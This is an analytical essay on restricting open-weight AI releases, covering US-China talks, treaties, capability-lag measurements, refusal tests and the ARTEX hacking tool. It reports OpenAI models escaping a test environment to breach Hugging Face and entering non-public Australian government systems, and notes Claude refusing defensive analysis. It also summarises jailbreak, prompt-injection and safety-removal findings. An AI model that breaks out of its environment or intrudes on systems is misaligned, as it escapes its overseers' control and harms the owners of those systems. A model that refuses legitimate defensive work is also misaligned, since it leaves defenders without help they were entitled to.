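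EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The article also describes a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. Because the model was American and the victim Australian, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. If someone had instead been running a private copy of an open-weight model, its developer might never have learned of the break-in, in which case it could not have told any government.

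Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI among other things. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of experts by early December, so the promised round probably did not take place in that form.

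Accounts of what the leaders agreed on also differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

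None of the three accounts mentions publishing model weights. The military understanding is a good example of parallel action, because each army has its own reasons for not letting software start a war. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What wider agreements ask of states

Other governments have also made agreements on AI, but none of these agreements limits the release of weights. The only binding one is the Council of Europe's convention, which China took no part in drafting. States that join it must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. A government could restrict a dangerous release to carry out the convention, but it could also do nothing about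 releases and still comply.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is not binding but deals more directly with powerful models. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They did not accept deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could have a model tested, get an alarming result and still publish the weights.

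France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their most powerful models closed, so the Call requires little change in how they release models. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did China, where most developers of the strongest open-weight models are based.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The appeal is not binding, and the framework could be a treaty, a declaration or something in between. Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

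### When a promise is enough

Whether a non-binding agreement works depends largely on what each developer would gain by breaking it. Suppose two developers each have a dangerous model and must decide whether to publish it. The table shows one developer's payoffs in invented units.

| This developer's choice | If the other withholds | If the other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 4 | 0 |
| Publish, when it prefers joint restraint | 3 | 2 |
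| Publish, when it gains most by publishing alone | 5 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the other developer withholds. Withholding is worth 4*q* on average. For a developer that prefers joint restraint, publishing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so it should withhold if *q* is above two thirds. If it thinks the other developer has a 50% chance of withholding, it publishes. If talks raise that to 80%, it withholds without being threatened.

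For a developer that gains most by publishing alone, publishing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2. That is more than the 4*q* it would get from withholding at every possible value of *q*, so reassurance cannot change its decision and a penalty is needed. A penalty of 1.5 units, in lost customers or fines, would lead it to withhold whenever *q* was above one half.

Some companies are probably close to the first kind. In September 2026, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but worried that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both decisions concerned development rather than release. A company that gives its weights away to win users for its other products is closer to the second kind, particularly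 if it doubts that its model is dangerous.

National law can supply the penalty without a treaty. Two governments could endorse a common test without any legal obligation, and each could then write it into its own law. China's proposed export rules would give open releases automatic licences, and the ministry could make those licences depend on passing the test. Moonshot would then have a legal duty to comply, even though Beijing had made no binding promise to Washington. Looser agreements can therefore lead to binding rules for companies, provided both governments want their companies to comply.

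Talks and shared standards are much weaker when a government gains from the release. Loke and Casper acknowledge that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls, and that officials on either side may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Either Beijing or Washington could approve a release it considered worth the risk without breaking any law. A treaty would at least make that approval a breach, though the other side would still need a way to respond.

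Reciprocity is one way to get each side to do more than it would alone. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes it the first principle of cooperation and applies it to reporting incidents and to methods of evaluating models, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. If one side stopped sending test results, the other could stop too. This works reasonably well for information, which the parties exchange repeatedly. It is a poor safeguard against the release of a dangerous model, because a government that retaliated by releasing one of its own would add to the harm.

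### Treaties that began as talks

Supporters of talks can reply that treaties often grow out of informal work. In 1976 a disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to study how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing earthquake data. The experts had no power to ban anything. They spent nearly twenty years testing ways to exchange and analyse the data, and when governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s, much of the technical work on monitoring was already done.

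Some of the equivalent work on AI has begun outside government. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that they discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and worked on a common understanding of "loss of control". A treaty on release would need a similar framework to determine which models it restricts, and two governments that already agreed on what the tiers meant could negotiate the rest much faster.

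The test-ban treaty also shows that technical work does not guarantee political support. Experts solved much of the technical problem, but the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

The history of treaties also doesn't show that most informal talks lead to one. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 200 informal processes and 20 treaties, 18 of which came out of those processes. Then 90% of the treaties began informally, but only 9% of the informal processes produced a treaty. Anyone who looks only at successful treaties will overestimate the chance that a new round of talks will end in one.

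Twenty years is also far too long for AI. Training costs are falling so fast that developers in countries outside the talks could probably build and publish comparable models within a few years. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the exchange between the two powers gradually grow into a wider network of regulators, but they want any such global forum to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". For someone who fears that a single release could be catastrophic, years of talks would help only if governments were also drafting binding rules.

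## The case against restricting release at all

Supporters of treaties, national rules and talks mostly agree that some models are too dangerous to publish. Others think open-weight models do more good than harm, so governments should not restrict their publication. Some of their objections are stronger against an effective treaty than an ineffective one. Under an American ban, a hospital in Kenya could still download a Chinese model, but if every capable state enforced a treaty, only the developer, its partners and perhaps a few governments would have the weights of a restricted model.

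### What people would lose

A company that runs a downloaded model doesn't risk losing it overnight the way Anthropic's customers lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also keep medical records and passwords on its own machines, and adapt the model without asking anyone's permission.

Local models also avoid the delay of sending data to a distant server and keep working when the connection fails. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which a delay of a few tens of milliseconds can matter. This is a weak argument against a treaty on frontier models, though, because such a treaty would probably not cover a model small enough to run on a drone.

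Open weights push prices down because any company with suitable computers can sell access to the same model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But chips improved and closed-model companies competed with one another over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from open weights.

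Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticizes open weights as "inherently decelerationist" because their low prices discourage investment in frontier models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if these are worth the extra money. If Ball is right, people who want to halt progress towards superintelligence have a reason to like open weights. A treaty that restricted release but not training would protect the revenue that pays for ever larger models.

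Publishing weights also lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. American government testers could study DeepSeek's models because they could download them. A developer can give selected researchers access to a closed model, but it then chooses who checks its work. The industry letter of July 2026 adds that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", since each can break or be broken into without outsiders noticing. A treaty limited to release could make this concentration worse, because governments and large companies would keep building stronger models for themselves.

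A narrow rule would preserve most of these benefits. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of legislative proposals, would cover only models that are capable of catastrophic harm and come from very large developers. Most downloads are of small models, which a rule like Anthropic's would presumably not cover. Opponents can still object that small models are getting better, so a rule that is narrow now may cover many more of them in a few years.

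### The letters of July 2026

After the launch of Kimi K3, reports that Washington might ban Chinese open-weight models led to two public letters in three days. The Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for smaller technology companies, sent its letter on 22 July. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counts 179 founders and companies as signatories, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and Proton, which sells private email.

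The start-ups argued that a ban, which they called a "tax on intelligence", would raise American companies' costs and strengthen the largest AI firms without stopping Chinese models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation".

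The start-ups also cited a survey of Y Combinator founders. According to the full letter, which Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The great majority used American hosting companies or their own hardware. This suggests that many start-ups would have to change how they work, but the letter doesn't give the number of respondents, and Y Combinator's founders are not typical of American business. Doshi's prediction also depends on how many respondents used Chinese models and how many could switch to American ones such as gpt-oss, which the survey figures don't show.

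The association also commissioned a YouGov poll of about 1,200 American adults, 71% of whom said that large technology companies had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). People can believe that without wanting anyone to publish dangerous models.

Large technology companies published their own letter on 24 July. It initially had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. The companies wrote that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition, give customers more control and help people defend themselves. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but rejected prohibition. They cited no survey or other figures for these claims.

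Many of the signatories would make money from more open models. Nvidia sells chips to run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Hugging Face distributes the files, and Y Combinator invests in companies that want cheap AI. Schnapper-Casteras, who also opposes a ban, is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his goal.

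OpenAI's position was particularly unclear. OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter a day or two after it came out, but Anthropic did not. The Decoder mentions claims that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after signing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic approached policymakers in parallel that July about Chinese open-weight models.

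Both letters were about American policy, so not all of their arguments apply to a treaty. If China enforced the same rule, foreign competitors would lose access to the same models as American start-ups. The start-ups would still pay more and depend on fewer suppliers.

### Countries that cannot train their own models

Few countries could replace a restricted model with one of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered the graphics chips that AI needs. The paper also reports that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%.

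A country without such clusters can still download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that most governments and universities will adapt open models to local languages and laws. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to foreign companies and accept that a foreign government could cut them off. Cheaper hosted access would not solve this problem, because they would still depend on a foreign supplier.

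Gomes also argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves risk instead of reducing it, because people would use forbidden tools in secret or turn to providers in countries with weaker rules. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

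These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased the total risk. An employee who secretly uses a public chatbot is still using a hosted service, whose developer can log the requests. Publishing weights also lets some use happen without supervision, because people can download a model and run it at home. A treaty that worked would leave people with no equally powerful model to switch to, although they could keep using older ones.

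For these reasons Gomes wants safeguards in the chips themselves. One design, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor on each AI chip to check that its owner follows agreed rules. Gomes proposes starting with three rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- A frontier model would run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
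- Chips would check in regularly with a licensing authority and lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so.

The rule on copying would make frontier models much less open. Anyone might be allowed to download the file, but they could run it only where the authority permitted. Gomes accepts that chips already in use would run for years without these controls, and small models can run on ordinary computers. The scheme would also need chipmakers' cooperation and, in Gomes' view, probably an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. So his alternative to restricting release might also need a treaty.

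### The marginal-risk test

Opponents of restriction often complain that critics blame open models for harm that would happen without them. The marginal-risk test is meant to prevent this. It compares the harm people would do if a developer published a model with the harm they would do if it didn't, using search engines, older open models and hosted closed ones:

marginal risk = expected harm with release − expected harm without it.

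Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks on hospitals in a year with existing tools, and 103 if a new model's weights were also public. The marginal harm of release is three attacks. Investigators might find that criminals used the new model in 40 of the 103 attacks, because many had switched to it, but 37 of those 40 would have happened anyway.

The Little Tech Association wants a strict version of this test to apply to American developers. They would be free to publish unless the government could show that release itself created a substantial risk, well above that of similar hosted access, and that no narrower safeguard would address it. Any lasting threshold would need a clear legal basis and standards that are public, objective and time-limited. Agencies would also have to compare the results of each control with what foreign models make possible.

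A government would therefore need to know what criminals can already do, and then test the same model both hosted with its safeguards and downloaded without them. The difference may be smaller than it looks. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on only ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. But a company that hosts a model can inspect the training examples or stop offering fine-tuning.

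The test is useful, but it can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If governments act only when a single release adds more than five attacks, ten successive models that add three each will all pass, even though together they raise the total from 100 to 130. Measuring each model against a fixed starting year would prevent this, but the measured increase would then include some attacks that had nothing to do with AI.

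The risk a release adds also depends heavily on what other countries do. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, an American release adds almost no risk, and the American government would struggle to justify stopping it. If neither a Chinese nor an American company has published such a model and a treaty binds both countries, the first release would add much more risk. The same model could therefore pass the test under national rules and fail it under a treaty.

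The risk of a rare disaster is hard to prove in advance. If a release created a 1% chance per year of a man-made pandemic, there would be an even chance of seeing none for 69 years. Officials would have to rely on tests before release instead of waiting for a record of harm. Amodei agrees that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, but would make it compulsory. The Little Tech Association would let the developer publish unless the government had already made its case. For the most capable models, it seems more sensible to make the developer wait, since nobody can withdraw the weights later.

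The benefits of releasing a model should also be measured against what existing open models provide. If a hospital can do its work with an open model from last year, publishing a stronger one helps the hospital only to the extent that it does that work better.

### Whether access favours defenders

The signatories of the industry letter think defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. They could point to an incident that same month, when two OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. According to Brookings, the company then made progress with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model.

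This is good evidence that an open model can help a defender when closed ones won't, but it doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, since a criminal can also use GLM-5.2 without safeguards. Anthropic could also have solved the immediate problem by giving Hugging Face a version with fewer refusals. Stout doubts that hosted services can protect everyone, because a $200-a-month subscription is far too expensive for billions of devices. Cheap local models could check emails for fraud and look for signs of intruders, but many of these jobs probably don't require a frontier model.

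Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon in days or weeks with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Giving defenders the same model therefore wouldn't help them much.

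Giving defenders a head start can make up for that difference in software, but hardly in biology. To use invented numbers, suppose attackers need 10 days to make use of a newly published model, and defenders need 30 days to find and fix the flaws it reveals. Giving defenders the model 20 days early closes the gap. If attackers need 60 days to make a virus and defenders need two years to develop and distribute a vaccine, the head start would have to be about 22 months, and few companies would hold back a finished model for that long.

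The promise of a narrow rule is also less reassuring in cybersecurity than elsewhere, because defenders often need the same skill that makes a model dangerous. A treaty that kept models with GLM-5.2's hacking skills from criminals would also have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, unless the model's developer had approved the company for access. Anthropic limits Mythos to selected organisations in this way, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. A large company might get approval quickly, but a small hospital under attack might not know whom to ask.

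Far fewer people need a model that can design a dangerous virus than need one that can repair software, so limiting access to vetted laboratories would hinder defenders much less. A treaty could restrict models only for their biological abilities and leave hacking to national law. But developers now build general-purpose models, and one that is dangerous in biology may also be the best available tool for repairing software. Its developer would have to remove the biological knowledge so that fine-tuning could not easily restore it, or keep the whole model closed.

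## How dangerous released models are and how fast they catch up

The need for a global rule depends partly on what people can do with existing open-weight models, and on how soon new ones will match today's best closed models. The best evidence is on hacking, because British and American government institutes have tested open and closed models on the same tasks. There is much less evidence on biology.

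### The lag in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the capability lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that scored about the same, then counted the months between their release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. A technical person without security training could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a handful of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates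 that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model tried it ten times.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, made a similar comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Another study rated models by how long their tasks take human professionals. The website 4o4-ai reports the study's results, based on a summary in the newsletter *Import AI*.

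| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
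| CAISI | Hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| 4o4-ai | Hacking, by human working time | GLM-5 | The closed frontier | 5.7 months |

AISI summarizes its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro doesn't fit that summary on The Last Ones, where it did worse than a model that had come out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier then. AISI gives cyber ranges like this one less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall through poor long-term planning. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

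Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models sometimes lack "a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but some of CAISI's scores are consistent with his suggestion. On GPQA Diamond, a public multiple-choice science test, GLM-5.2 got 91% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 93%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 got 42% and Mythos Preview got 80%. Nearly every strong model now does well on GPQA, and developers may have trained on its questions, so estimates of the lag based on public tests are probably too short.

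An AISI report on trends in frontier AI uses outside data to estimate that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to eight months in general ability. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology, but the AISI report finds that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments fail. If open-weight models lag by about as much in biology, they have probably reached that level or soon will.

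The most direct biology test of an open-weight model is more than a year old. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high biological risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. These results were reassuring about that one release, but much stronger open-weight models have come out since.

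### When an open-weight model might match the best closed ones

AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably higher than 78%.

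The conditions were easy for an attacker because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so OpenAI's ordinary customers might not get the same help. For an open-weight model, though, a test without safeguards is realistic.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between early January and early April 2027. April is the better guess, because Zero Energy is a range and GLM-5.2 trailed by almost seven months on ranges. If the lag were instead six to ten months, as in 2025, a match would come between March and July. Governments usually take much longer than either lag to finish a treaty.

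On AISI's figures, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November, but this forecast could easily be wrong. AISI measured how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models released up to February 2026, and warns that open-weight models may not repeat the larger jumps that closed models, including Mythos Preview, made in April.

Kimi K3's test results give some idea of how close released models were to the best closed ones in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together just before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best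 closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

ExploitBench also casts some doubt on RANE's description of GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. In CAISI's own run, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. But the test measures how well a model exploits a known flaw it is given, and GLM-5.2 may be relatively better at finding flaws.

K3 looked stronger on The Last Ones, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The two most reliable closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

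One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, about the same as in a single attempt with the best closed model. Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full run on a range at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A criminal with thousands of possible victims may therefore find an open-weight model good enough well before it matches the best closed models. But if the attacker has a single well-guarded target, nine noisy failures would probably alert the defenders.

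The lag also depends on how Chinese developers catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. A model trained this way may learn to handle common problems without learning to work through rare ones. If so, open-weight models could stay further behind on the hardest attacks than on general tests, and American companies could lengthen the lag by limiting distillation. The lag could also end immediately if a single developer published a frontier model's weights.

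### What the models refuse

CAISI also tests how often Chinese open-weight models help with harmful requests. In September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in their work, for example by sending fraudulent emails.

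GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits without mentioning a crime. Defenders need help with such tasks too, so whether to refuse them is partly a choice about which users to serve. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored these answers for willingness and detail but didn't check whether they were correct, so the results don't measure how useful GLM-5.2 would be to somebody making a weapon.

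Most refusal tests also don't try hard to get harmful answers. CTC at West Point, an American military centre that studies terrorism, put harmful questions to 23 open-weight and four closed models in three versions, one stating a wish to do harm, one neutral and one posing as a researcher. It asked each version only once and never followed up a refusal, so it treats its figures as minimums. CAISI also left the models' trained refusals in place, although anyone who has the weights can remove them.

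### Whether safeguards last after release

According to AISI, people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's own testers had little need to do this with V4-Pro, which refused a few hacking tasks but not persistently enough to impede the evaluation.

Some researchers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested leading methods and found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat them. They warn that inventors' own tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is, because those tests cover only some of the possible attacks.

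Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They still hadn't learned most of the missing knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand.

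That much further training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula. This is little compute, so a determined state could do much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and an experiment on small models can't rule this out.

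Filtering is less promising for hacking, because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. Removing all of that knowledge would probably leave a poor programming model that few people wanted. In July 2026 AISI concluded that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. A release treaty might therefore be able to permit strong models with filtered biological knowledge, but it would have no equally good way to make a strong programming model safe to publish.

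### What people have done with them

The clearest evidence of real harm involves ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it carry out much of a break-in by itself. A Chinese engineer posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. It was meant for testing a network's security with the owner's consent, but criminals and state hackers soon used it too.

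According to the FBI alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also used it against customers of ConnectWise, an American software company, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike, a security firm, found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that US officials have also linked ARTEX to breaches at the CIA and the FBI.

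ARTEX works with both open and closed models, so these attacks can't all count as harm from released weights. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the FBI found attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models and attributed this to their low cost, reasonable ability and lack of visible guardrails. But the finding doesn't separate attackers who ran downloaded weights from those who used a hosted service. Greig also describes an Amazon investigation of groups that stole login keys for AI services and used them to pay for further attacks. A ban on releasing weights would not directly stop either kind of hosted use.

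The South Korean case involved a mix of AI tools. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming tool. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) also names DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. GLM-5.3's weights apparently became public later in October, after the breaches of late September and early October, so the attacker probably used that model through a hosted service.

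In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were issuing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the centre attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to programs like ARTEX, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. GLM-5.2 had been available since June, so before the rise attackers may have lacked a program like ARTEX rather than a capable model.

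The centre adds that attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of it. On the marginal-risk test, much of this harm might therefore have happened anyway, though more slowly and at greater expense.

ARTEX's history supports the claim that nobody can recall a release. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to security researchers, and publicity probably drew many new users, but deleting the original did not stop the spread.

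There seems to be no public case of anyone using an open-weight model in a biological attack, but such attacks are so rare that this is only weakly reassuring.

### Measurements that would settle it

The quickest useful check would be to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. Moonshot published the model's weights seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is the longest lag in AISI's range. If K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview, the lag would not have grown beyond that range despite a large jump in closed models' abilities, and open-weight equivalents of GPT-6 Astra by mid-2027 would look likely. If it fell well short, governments would have more time before open-weight models caught up.

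AISI could also repeat the Zero Energy test with the setup error corrected and a security team defending the network. If GPT-6 Astra then usually failed, releasing an equally capable model would be much less alarming. Counting the failed attempts that defenders noticed would also help show whether many cheap attempts can make up for a less reliable model.

In cases of actual misuse, investigators would need to record which model the attacker used and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines or on a hosted service. This is sometimes possible, since CrowdStrike has recovered transcripts of AI agents at work from one ARTEX controller. If most attackers used hosted services, governments could do more by requiring those services to screen their customers than by restricting release. If most ran their own copies, only limits on release, better defences or arrests would help.

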